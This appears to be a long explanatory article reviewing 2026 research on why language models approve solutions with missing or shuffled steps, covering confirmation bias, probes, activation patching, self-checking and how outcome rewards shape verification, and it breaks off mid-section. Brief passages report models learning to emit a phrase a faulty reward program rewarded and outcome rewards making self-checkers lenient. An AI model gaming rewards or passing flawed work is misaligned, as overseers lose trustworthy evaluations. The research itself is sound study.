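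In one problem, Henry goes on a 60-mile bike trip. He stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the stops? The damaged solution goes from 60 − 20 = 40, the miles remaining after the first stop, directly to the answer of 25 miles. The deleted step is 40 − 15 = 25.

Every remaining statement in this solution is true, so checking them one by one won't expose the gap. The grader has to check whether the earlier statements are enough to derive the answer. When a premise is missing, the grader has to trace every fact in the solution back to the problem. These two flaws test completeness most directly. A shuffled solution still contains every step, so the overall score on VAIR measures more than completeness.

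The two control sets had 861 solutions each. One contained the original, flawless solutions, and the other contained solutions by Gemini 3 Flash that had faulty reasoning and a wrong answer.

The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant accurate and complete. Sun and colleagues counted a grade of 3 as correct for a flawless solution and any lower grade as correct for a flawed one. A model therefore got credit for taking one point off a flawed solution, even if it did so for the wrong reason.

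### Grades by model and by flaw

All nine models reasoned at high effort. They solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the flawless solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse at grading flawed solutions that had the right answer.

| Model | Flawed solutions with right answers that it marked down |
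| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| o1 | 25.2% |

GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4% of these flawed solutions and to more than 90% of the flawless ones, so even it did not approve every solution with a right answer.

Small differences between models may not mean much. Sun and colleagues reported 47.9% for GPT-5.4 in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, which put it below GPT-5, but in the revised version it is above.

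The models caught most of the circular reasoning, but many had trouble with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 outperformed the others mainly on missing premises and shuffled steps. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to about 166 flawed solutions in total, so it must have caught at least a quarter of the 228 with missing steps.

Sun and colleagues report exact figures for each type of flaw for three open reasoning models, which they also used to study the causes. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions each model rejected.

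| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Missing premises | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 | 17.2 | 50.0 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 | 13.7 | 37.5 |

Specialised judges had the same weakness. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models, which learn to score the individual steps of a solution, and the decision model Jev. The four models caught 74% to 91% of the circular solutions but only 18% to 49% of those with missing steps. The researchers suggest that a process reward model may approve a step that is valid in itself even when the steps it depends on are missing. A deleted step also gets no score, so the step scores don't show that it is missing.

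### People also overlooked missing steps

Sun and colleagues gave a similar test to 195 adults in the United States, all with at least a secondary education. Each person attempted three school word problems and graded nine solutions, using the same instructions and examples as the models. Participants solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly marked down 74.5% of the solutions that had right answers but flawed reasoning. The gap between these two rates, 6.3 percentage points, is much smaller than the models' gaps.

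But people were close to chance on missing steps too, so their overall score of 74.5% doesn't show that they are good at noticing omissions. If the four kinds of flaw were equally common in their test, they must have caught about 83% of the other three kinds to reach that score.

The gap between solving and grading is also a poor way to compare people with models, because being worse at solving makes the gap smaller. Claude Fable 5 marked down more of the flawed solutions than people did, yet its gap of at least 11 points is larger than theirs.

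People were also stricter, which helps catch flaws. They withheld full marks from 16.9% of the flawless solutions, while the models did so for 3.4% to 9.5%. The share of flawed solutions marked down, minus this false-alarm rate, is about 58 percentage points for people, at least 74 for Claude Fable 5 and at most 48 for GPT-5. The comparison is still rough because the models' test also included the harder competition problems.

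### How a right answer affects the grade

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' failures to answer confirmation bias, in which a model approves the reasoning too readily because the solution's answer matches its own.

The control sets can't establish this, because the solutions with wrong answers contain other kinds of errors, such as arithmetic slips or wrong formulas, which may be easier to spot. The researchers did rule out one difference, the writing style. When Gemini 3 Flash imitated the style of the original solutions, five leading models still caught 89% to almost 100% of its wrong solutions. The researchers used three other methods to test the bias itself.

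#### Labelled chains of thought

Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, labelled the graders' chains of thought, or summaries where the developer hides the full text. The labels show whether a grader first solved the problem itself or went through the solution step by step, and whether it missed the flaw, noticed it but excused it, or penalised it.

Graders often solved the problem themselves. They often missed or excused flaws when the answer was right, but rarely when it was wrong. For example, DeepSeek R1 identified that Henry's solution never mentions the 15 miles, but assumed that the student had done the subtraction mentally and gave full marks.

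These labels describe the failures but don't establish their causes. In a check of 100 chains, the labels for the grader's method matched a human's 73% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance. The instructions to Claude Haiku 5.5 also defined "independent solving" as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so the label already includes part of the failure. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

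#### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text. Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the reasoning in a solution is valid, using flawless solutions that a model had approved and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the best probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had approved.

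The researchers conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning. But in the probe's training examples, the model had approved every flawless solution and rejected every flawed one, so the probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was valid. Such a probe would fail on flawed solutions that the model approved.

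Further probes tracked the model's representations throughout its chain of thought. For flawed solutions that the model went on to approve, the estimated probability that it represented the reasoning as valid rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8. This rise could also just reflect the model forming its verdict.

Training a probe on all three groups avoids this problem, but the results are hard to reconcile. In the main analysis, such a probe was close to chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had approved. In the breakdown by flaw, a probe trained on the same groups classified 84% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, while the model rejected only 23%. The probe must therefore have correctly classified most of the shuffled solutions that the model approved.

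The probes detected 57% to 70% of the solutions with missing steps across the three models, while the models themselves rejected 14% to 41%. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that models often detect a flaw internally but still approve the solution. However, the breakdown does not report how often the probes wrongly flagged flawless solutions, and the 57% for GPT-oss-20B is not much better than guessing. It is therefore unclear whether a model that approves a solution with a missing step has detected the gap internally.

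#### Replacing the answer's activations

The third method changes what the model computes about the answer. It works as follows:

1. Take a flawed solution that the model approved and raise its answer by one, for example from 25 to 26.
2. Run the model on the changed solution and save its activations at the position of the answer.
3. Run the model on the original solution, but replace its activations at that position with the saved ones. Then let it write its verdict.

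The text still contains 25, but the model processes that part as if it were 26. The table shows how often an approval turned into a rejection. For comparison, the second column shows the effect of changing the number in the text itself.

| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
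| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

This is the strongest of the three analyses because the flaw stays the same and only the answer changes. It shows that a right answer helps a flawed solution pass. The effect was similar for all four flaws, and for solutions with missing steps, 46% to 61% of the verdicts flipped.

A solution that ends in 26 is wrong, so a grader should reject it whether or not it notices the missing subtraction. Rejections after the answer is replaced therefore don't show that the right answer had stopped the models from noticing the flaw. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B rejected a circular solution after the replacement, but the reason it gave was a wrong coefficient in the answer. A more direct test would remove the answer and ask whether the remaining steps are enough to derive it.

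Qwen3-4B still approved about half of the solutions after the researchers had changed the answer in the text, so comparing answers can't explain every approval. The researchers first called the right answer "responsible for" the bias, but in the revised version of the paper they more cautiously call it "a causal factor". They suspect that outcome rewards encourage the bias, but did not test this.

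### Obvious gaps and serious ones

DeepSeek R1's full marks for Henry's solution are defensible. The missing subtraction is easy to supply, and every written solution leaves something out. How much it may leave out depends on the reader and the grading rules. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether proofs were complete. Under the instructions, a proof could contain small, easily fixed slips and use well-known theorems, but it was incomplete if it left out algebra-heavy steps.

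The grading rules for VAIR were less clear about missing steps than about some of the other flaws. They required a complete answer for full marks and listed "logical leaps" as a significant error. But of the six graded examples the models saw, one had its steps in the wrong order and another used an invented premise, while none had a deleted step. The people in the study got the same instructions, so their near-chance results on missing steps may also reflect an unclear standard.

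Unclear rules can't fully explain the open models' failures, though. For the analyses of their activations, these models received stricter instructions to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right. They still approved 59% to 86% of the solutions with missing steps.

Some of the circular solutions are also open to dispute. In one, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the student claims, with a lot of invented jargon, that Jeff must have 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks because its reasoning amounted to the equation t + 2t = 60. According to the label for this chain of thought, the student never wrote such an equation. But the student did write that 20 is the number that makes 60 when combined with its double, which is the same condition in words. The solution leaves out only the working that leads from the equation to 20.

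A gap can matter much more in harder proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares human and model grades for university-level proofs. One problem concerned the dual of a plane graph, a second network built from the regions of the first. The proof needed the original network to be connected, but one solution did not state this assumption. The human expert gave the solution 0.5 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 and did not mention the omission, but GPT-5.2 Pro identified it. This is only one case, but the gap is more serious than a skipped subtraction because the argument fails without the assumption.

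The improvement from o1 to Claude Fable 5 suggests that reasoning models do not inevitably approve flawed solutions with right answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve how their models evaluate reasoning. But the best models stood out on missing premises and shuffled steps, the two flaws the graded examples illustrated. They may have become better at applying the examples rather than at finding gaps in general. Adding an example with a deleted step would help distinguish these explanations.

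### Solutions with more steps removed

Deleting more steps makes it harder to argue that a reader can easily fill the gap. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to MATH problems in which human annotators had approved every step, and deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from each solution. At the median length of 13 steps, the largest deletion removes six of the eight middle steps.

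Three models then scored how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Only o4-mini is described as a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 also produced reference scores after seeing the original solution and the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
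| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three models gave lower scores as more steps were removed, but their scores were higher than the reference at every level of removal. With 70% of the middle steps gone, o4-mini still gave 57% of the solutions a score of at least 3. Its scores were almost the same as those of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, so this comparison gives little sign that training to reason helps.

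The models were much better at spotting a wrong step. When Mittal and Arike replaced one step with a plausible but illogical one and asked about that step, o4-mini caught 92% of the replacements and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the original steps. But this task was easier because the question identified the step to check.

The size of the overrating is uncertain because a model, rather than people, produced the reference scores, and seeing the deleted steps may have made that model stricter than a fair grader. The test also used only one set of instructions. Still, as in VAIR, models gave high marks to solutions that lacked necessary steps.

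Another approach is to have a model create the gap itself. One test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) had a model write a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then judge, in a separate prompt, whether the reasoning was incomplete. Ten models judged it incomplete in only 46% of cases overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%. But a model that found no gap may have been right, because it may have written complete reasoning despite the instruction.

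The instructions' example of incomplete reasoning says that 11 is prime because it isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that a full justification would need further checks, such as divisibility by 5, but these are unnecessary. Any whole number above 1 that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 11 is about 3.3, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that need checking.

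## Whether longer reasoning or a second look repairs omissions

A model that overlooks gaps in other people's solutions might still catch its own if it reasons for longer or tries again. Programming tasks can test this because each states several requirements and running the code shows whether it works. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) gave 100 Python tasks to six reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and QwQ.

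### Requirements missing from a plan

The models had to set out their reasoning in numbered steps, about six per task on average. Three graduate students then judged each trace. For completeness, they listed the requirements in the task and marked the ones that the steps addressed:

completeness score = requirements addressed / requirements stated

In the paper's worked example, the program had to generate a random string of a permitted length, use only the supplied letters, evaluate a similarity and return a tuple. No step in the trace mentioned the tuple. The paper scores the trace 4/5, but its description lists only four requirements, which would make the score 3/4.

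The annotators found completeness problems in 44.5% of the 600 traces, but faulty logic in only 7.5%. The 44.5% overstates how often the models overlooked a stated requirement, because it includes traces that broke off and traces that ignored unusual inputs (32.2% of all traces). In one case, the annotators faulted a model for not planning for missing columns or non-numeric scores, which the task never mentioned. In a clearer omission, the task was to double every number in some data, including numbers inside longer text, but the model's plan covered only text that was entirely numeric.

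Five of the six models had average completeness scores above 0.9. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 0.994, yet its code passed the tests on only 40 of the 100 tasks, so most of its failures must have had causes other than incompleteness. The annotators saw only the numbered steps, so they may have missed requirements that a model considered without giving them a step.

To test the effect of length, Xue and colleagues told the models to retry their failed tasks with 10% to 100% more steps. Some models solved more tasks at one length, such as 50% or 80% more steps, but the gains did not grow with length. In one successful retry, the model went from six steps to nine and added plans for handling a missing file and an empty table. But a model can succeed on a retry by luck, so isolated gains are weak evidence that the extra steps helped.

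Removing steps did more damage. On ordinary tasks, the models often still succeeded with 10% to 30% fewer steps, but on hard tasks most failed after a 10% cut. The hard-task result is tentative because each model had originally solved only two to five of those tasks. In one example, a model that had to use four steps instead of seven omitted reading the input file and writing the output from its plan.

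More reasoning effort made little difference to o3-mini. Its average completeness score was 0.959 at low effort, 0.964 at medium and 0.954 at high, and it solved 46, 54 and 52 tasks respectively.

### Sound steps that don't establish the answer

A trace can also fall short when it contains no wrong step. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, measured how often this happens on questions that require combining several facts. They use two definitions:

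- A trace is locally sound if every substantive step follows from the evidence and the earlier steps.
- A trace is globally sufficient if it addresses the question asked and its statements establish the submitted answer.

Three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B, answered 866 questions each. The prompt contained all the necessary evidence and an instruction to write a structured chain of thought. Two people annotated each response in stages, so that knowing the answer would not bias their judgment of the steps. They first judged the steps and whether the trace addressed the question, without seeing the model's answer. They then saw that answer and judged whether the trace established it. They saw the correct answer last. They disagreed on 31.7% of the responses, and another person settled those disagreements.

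| | Sufficient | Insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step sound | 1,914 | 145 |
| At least one unsound step | 371 | 168 |

Of the traces with only sound steps, 7.0% failed to establish the submitted answer. These made up 46.3% of all insufficient traces, so checking the steps one by one would miss nearly half of them.

Only 25 of the 145, about 1% of all responses, were omissions, in which the model addressed the right question but stopped short of an answer. In 69 others, the model reached the correct answer in its trace but submitted a different one. For example, when asked whether *Moonstruck* or *Please Give* had the director who was born first, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that it was *Moonstruck*, then answered "Please Give". In the remaining 51, the model pursued the wrong question. Unfinished reasoning was therefore rare here, though the questions needed only a few facts and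 the prompt supplied them all.

Chu and colleagues also tested automatic checkers, setting each to flag at most 5% of the reliable traces. Three checkers that compare statements with the evidence caught no more than 11% of the 145. A language model that judged only whether the trace established the answer caught 16 of the 25 unfinished ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a second look is more likely to find omissions if it targets them directly.

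### Second attempts

A second look can produce a nearly complete plan without producing working code. Xue and colleagues had o3-mini rewrite its reasoning on 26 tasks where that reasoning had been flawed and its code had failed. In one version they told it what kind of problem the reasoning had, and in the other they gave it only the task and its old reasoning. o3-mini solved one task in each version, leaving 24 of the 26 unsolved, even though the rewritten reasoning had average completeness scores of 0.98 to 0.99.

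Liu and colleagues tested self-checking on GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. It reviewed its own answers to 200 problems from AIME and 200 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A rejection counted as valid only if the answer was wrong and the model identified the exact error. The table shows the percentage of rejections that were valid.

| Instruction | GPQA | AIME |
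| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept unless something contradicts the answer | 20.6 | 22.6 |
| No special rule | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Accept only if every part has support | 27.3 | 29.0 |

Even with the strict rule, more than 70% of the rejections either were of correct answers or gave the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues conclude that strictness improves the reasoning behind rejections. But the strict rule beat the plain prompt by only two to three points, and with at most 200 rejections per test, a difference that small could easily be chance. Many of these problems are also too hard for GPT-4o-mini, and a model that can't solve a problem may be unable to find the error in an answer, however thoroughly it checks.

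Writing a test question avoids that difficulty, because it takes little calculation but the question has to meet several conditions. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short trick questions. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Each new item had to be clear and simple, have a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and not copy a published item.

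23.0% of the first attempts met all the conditions. The researchers then told each model which items had failed and had it replace them. In most cases, the model first explained the failure and wrote advice for itself. The replacements raised the share of valid items to 44.1%.

Much of that gain could come from having another try. About 27% of the replacements were valid, not much more than the 23% of first attempts. Replacements did worse than first attempts when the models had to invent items (13% valid, compared with 17%) and better when they could adapt existing trick questions (44%, compared with 29%). A plain instruction to try again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice.

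When a replacement failed, it had the same kind of fault as before 85% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 75%, because a few faults were so common. One example suggests that models sometimes check a condition but get the fact wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini checked a riddle about lily pads against the rule on copying, concluded that it was not on the test, and used it. The riddle is one of the test's original items, and the model chose it again on the second attempt.

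The five reasoning models in the study gained about 22 points on average, the same as the other three. A separate statistical comparison in the paper gives much smaller gains and puts the reasoning models slightly behind, which doesn't match the paper's figures for the individual models. Weatherhead and colleagues told the models which items had failed, so the study can't show whether the models would have noticed the failures themselves. The judges were also language models, and they agreed only moderately with people.

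### Noticing a missing condition and answering anyway

Sometimes a model notices an omission but ignores it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied questions that lack a necessary fact, such as a question that asks for the area of a rectangle but gives only its length. The right response is to say that the information is insufficient. They used a language model to read the traces of two reasoning models and judge whether they had recognised that something was missing.

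DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1 detected the missing information in 45.3% of cases but declined to answer in only 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and declined in 21.1%. Both therefore answered in about 60% of the cases where they had detected the gap. Longer reasoning would not necessarily help in those cases, because the model has already found what is missing.

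The proposed remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before it starts to solve it. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and say so. Training begins with 1,091 examples of this format, then rewards the model for acting consistently with its verdict and for getting a correct result. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of incomplete questions on which the model noticed the problem, the percentage on which it declined to answer, and the percentage of complete questions it answered correctly.

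| Method | Distilled R1 | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.3 / 18.6 / 91.8 | 52.9 / 21.1 / 97.5 |
| Prompt to check the information first | 56.5 / 52.7 / 89.1 | 72.8 / 65.8 / 94.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without the format | 64.7 / 52.7 / 90.3 | 69.4 / 63.6 / 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 / 88.5 / 86.8 | 72.9 / 72.4 / 93.4 |

The remedy almost eliminated cases in which a model detected the problem and answered anyway, partly because the format calls for the model to stop as soon as it declares a question unanswerable. Detection is harder. After training, the distilled model detected far more of the missing facts, but Qwen3 detected no more than it did with a simple prompt and still missed over a quarter. Both models also became too cautious, declining to answer 5% to 8% of the complete questions.

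The better results came with less reasoning, as the average response to incomplete questions fell from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. Checking early for missing information worked better than a long attempt to solve the problem, at least for questions where the right response is to stop.

### Visible checking and correct answers

If reflection in a trace shows that a model is checking its work, traces with more of it should be more likely to end in correct answers. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o recorded which kinds of behavior appeared in each response. For each kind, the researchers calculated its "lift":

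lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent)

The table shows the results for text questions and for questions with images, in percentage points.

| Behavior | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting an earlier step | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Considering alternatives or cases | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expressing doubt | −13.9 | −16.1 |

All three were much more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Corrections, for example, appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of the ordinary models' responses. Considering alternatives, the closest of the three to an exhaustive check, had almost no relation to correctness. But the label records only whether a model considered alternatives, not whether it covered every one, and most of the questions didn't require covering every one.

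Hard questions prompt more doubt and more errors, which could explain the negative figures for doubt. To remove this effect, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared the answers within each problem. With reasoning on, answers with a correction were right 27 percentage points more often than answers without one. The difference was 5 points for considering alternatives and about 1 point for expressing doubt. For corrections, it rose to 39 points in traces that contained a detected failure.

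Visible self-correction is a useful sign, mainly that a model has recovered from a mistake. It may be less informative in larger models. In Alibaba's models for questions with images, its lift fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. These are correlations, and GPT-4o could see the correct answers when it labelled the traces. That access matters most for the study's strongest predictor, whether a model's confidence matched the quality of its reasoning, because GPT-4o may have been more likely to label a model overconfident when it could see that the answer was wrong.

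### More reasoning from the same model

The most favourable early evidence for long reasoning comes from puzzles in which one wrong entry makes the whole solution wrong. In *LR2Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave models 850 crosswords, sudokus and other puzzles, and scored both individual entries and complete solutions.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Entries right | Whole puzzles right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
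| o1-preview | yes | 58.7% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | no | 43.7% | 3.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | yes | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 29.9% | 0.6% |

Chen and colleagues stress how low these scores are, but the differences between models are just as interesting. QwQ got fewer entries right than Qwen2.5, partly because it left about a third of the entries blank, yet it solved far more whole puzzles. The reasoning models' advantage was thus much greater when every entry had to be right. All these models are now old, and they differ in other ways besides whether they reason.

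Switching reasoning on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. On SATA-Bench, where a model must select every correct option, this made no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results are more positive for counting, where skipping one item makes the total wrong. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compares 90 models with reasoning on and off. In one line of models, those that gained the most could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning but 70 to 85 with it. The traces often counted the items several times, in groups with subtotals. This repeated checking led some models to use all 32,768 of their tokens on sequences of 40 to 100 items. One model did worse with reasoning on because it ran out of tokens on every sequence longer than 40 items.

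Agents benefited even more in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where an episode counts as complete only if the agent finishes all five tasks. The table shows the share of 20 episodes each agent completed at low and high reasoning effort. "Drift" is a harder version of the test.

| Agent | Basic version | With drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% → 100% | 10% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% → 100% | 60% → 100% |

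At low effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro quit early in every episode it failed. More reasoning almost eliminated these failures, which is the most direct evidence here that longer reasoning can keep a model from stopping too soon. Claude Sonnet 5's problem at low effort was that it kept going until it reached the limit of 100 actions. Both agents could act and see the results, which a model working only from its own text can't do.

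Reasoning can also help with some conditions and hurt with others. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models with reasoning on and off. The models had to follow instructions such as using no commas or writing a certain number of words, and a program checked the results. With reasoning on, the share of prompts on which a model satisfied every instruction fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points in the Qwen3 models and rose by 0 to 3.3 in the Hunyuan models.

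These small changes combine larger ones in opposite directions. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning raised success by 5.3 points on instructions that apply to the whole answer, such as those that require counting or coordinating its parts. It lowered success by 8.5 points on instructions about exact details, where one stray comma is enough to fail. Much of that loss came from changes in answer length, as it shrank to about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length. Senthil Kumar defined the two groups of instructions after seeing the Qwen3 results, which could have exaggerated the contrast, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. The gain is relevant because an exhaustive check involves keeping track of the whole answer, but a model that improves at this while making more errors in details may still satisfy all the conditions no more often than before.

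The effect of extra reasoning effort varies between models too. On 200 six-step questions about physical apparatus in *CaveBench* (2026), going from low to high effort raised the exact-match score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *CaveBench* suggests that more reasoning may make a model attend to more details of an image without ensuring that it reads them correctly. A more exhaustive check can then introduce errors, because the model has more details to misread.

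*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models can keep reasoning when told not to, so comparisons with reasoning switched off may understate its effect. Comparisons on single questions can also make long reasoning look more thorough than it is across a larger job. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), reasoning models had one token budget for a whole exam. They worked through the questions in order, used much of the budget on the early ones, and left more unattempted on longer exams. Explicit planning spread their effort more evenly and improved coverage, but the models still did not prioritize questions that were worth more or easier to solve.

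## How training could create or close the gap

Liu and colleagues suspect that models check only the obvious condition because, in training, that was nearly always enough. In scientific texts, a reader can usually look up the support for a claim directly, and most training tasks reward finding one piece of support. They tested neither part of this explanation. With an outcome reward, the mechanism would work as follows:

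1. In some attempts at a task the model checks only the obvious condition, and in others it checks every condition.
2. If the obvious condition decides the answer, both kinds of attempt earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the thorough ones.
3. If a less obvious condition decides the answer, only the thorough attempts reliably earn the reward, and training makes them more likely.

A toy calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how the incentive fades. Suppose a hidden condition decides a share q of the tasks and the obvious condition decides the rest. A solver who always skips the hidden condition is right on 1 − q of the tasks, so checking it can add at most q to the average reward. If the extra checking also causes errors on a share e of the other tasks, the gain is

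q − (1 − q)e.

With q = 2% and e = 3%, this is about −0.9 percentage points, so the reward would favour checking less.

Training also can't reward a thorough attempt that the model never makes. If the model checks everything in 1% of its attempts, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will include a thorough one (1 − 0.99¹⁶). With q = 2%, the model would then learn about checking from only about 3 tasks in 1,000. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) loosely supports the idea that rarity matters. In its experiments on sums, a deliberately faulty program also rewarded any response containing a certain phrase. The model learned to write "to the result", which was already common in its responses, but not the rarer "Let me verify". The two phrases also differed in how they related to correct answers, so rarity may not be the only reason.

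The value of q in real training data is unknown, and it depends on what the questions ask. For example, a solver who misses the solution 0 to n² = 3n still earns the full reward if the question asks for the sum of the solutions, because the sum is 3 either way. The same solver earns nothing if the question asks for the number of solutions, because it answers 1 instead of 2. Some mathematics problems, and programming tasks with thorough tests, could therefore teach a model to check that its answer is complete, even though the reward depends only on the outcome.

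### Checking before and after reinforcement learning

If outcome rewards taught models to check, a model that became better at solving problems should also become better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three sizes of Qwen2.5, which is not a reasoning model. Through reinforcement learning, which is training with rewards, they trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another to judge its own solutions correctly. The table shows how often each copy then correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

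| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging solutions. The results for the two smaller models fit this conclusion, but it may not hold for larger models, because the largest one tested gained almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. The test also counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, so it can't show whether training helps models notice omissions.

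The models trained only to judge unexpectedly solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which advanced reasoning models write good solutions but often can't judge them reliably. The model's developers added self-checking to its training and report that it then learned faster and solved problems better.

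Outcome rewards can encourage over-acceptance, at least in tiny models. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 16 million parameters to multiply numbers and solve sudokus. The models labelled each step right or wrong after producing it, and retried the steps they labelled wrong. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward raised accuracy on multiplication problems like those used in training. But the models also rejected fewer correct steps and accepted more wrong ones, so they had become more lenient rather than better at distinguishing correct steps from wrong ones.

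Yu and colleagues explain this by the cost of retrying. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, r the chance of rejecting a right step, and a the chance of accepting a wrong one. In their simplified model, the average number of attempts for each accepted step is

1 / (μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)a).

Suppose 80% of proposed steps are right. A strict checker that rejects 30% of right steps and accepts 10% of wrong ones needs 1.72 attempts on average per accepted step, and 97% of the steps it accepts are right. A lenient checker that rejects 10% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones needs 1.28 attempts, but 92% of the steps it accepts are right. If training limits the number of attempts, a model with the lenient checker may finish more problems and earn more reward. Yu and colleagues used models without natural language, and they caution that their results may not carry over to large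 language models.

In larger models, reinforcement learning seems to do little to improve reflection after a first answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after such training. After training, the first answer in the trace was right more often, by 7.7 and 4.6 percentage points. The reflection after that answer contributed only 0.1 and 0.3 points more. But a model can check conditions before it states a first answer, and this method would count the benefit of those checks as part of the first answer.

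*CLUE* (2025) suggests the opposite. Its method uses a model's activations to pick out correct solutions, and it worked better with two models trained by reinforcement learning than with two trained mainly on examples. But these were four different models, so something other than the training method could explain the difference.

### Outcome rewards and the quality of reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding right answers also improves the reasoning. They were responding to a finding that the original model often catches up with its trained version on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer, when K is large. This suggests that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. But with enough attempts, a model can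 also guess a short numerical answer.

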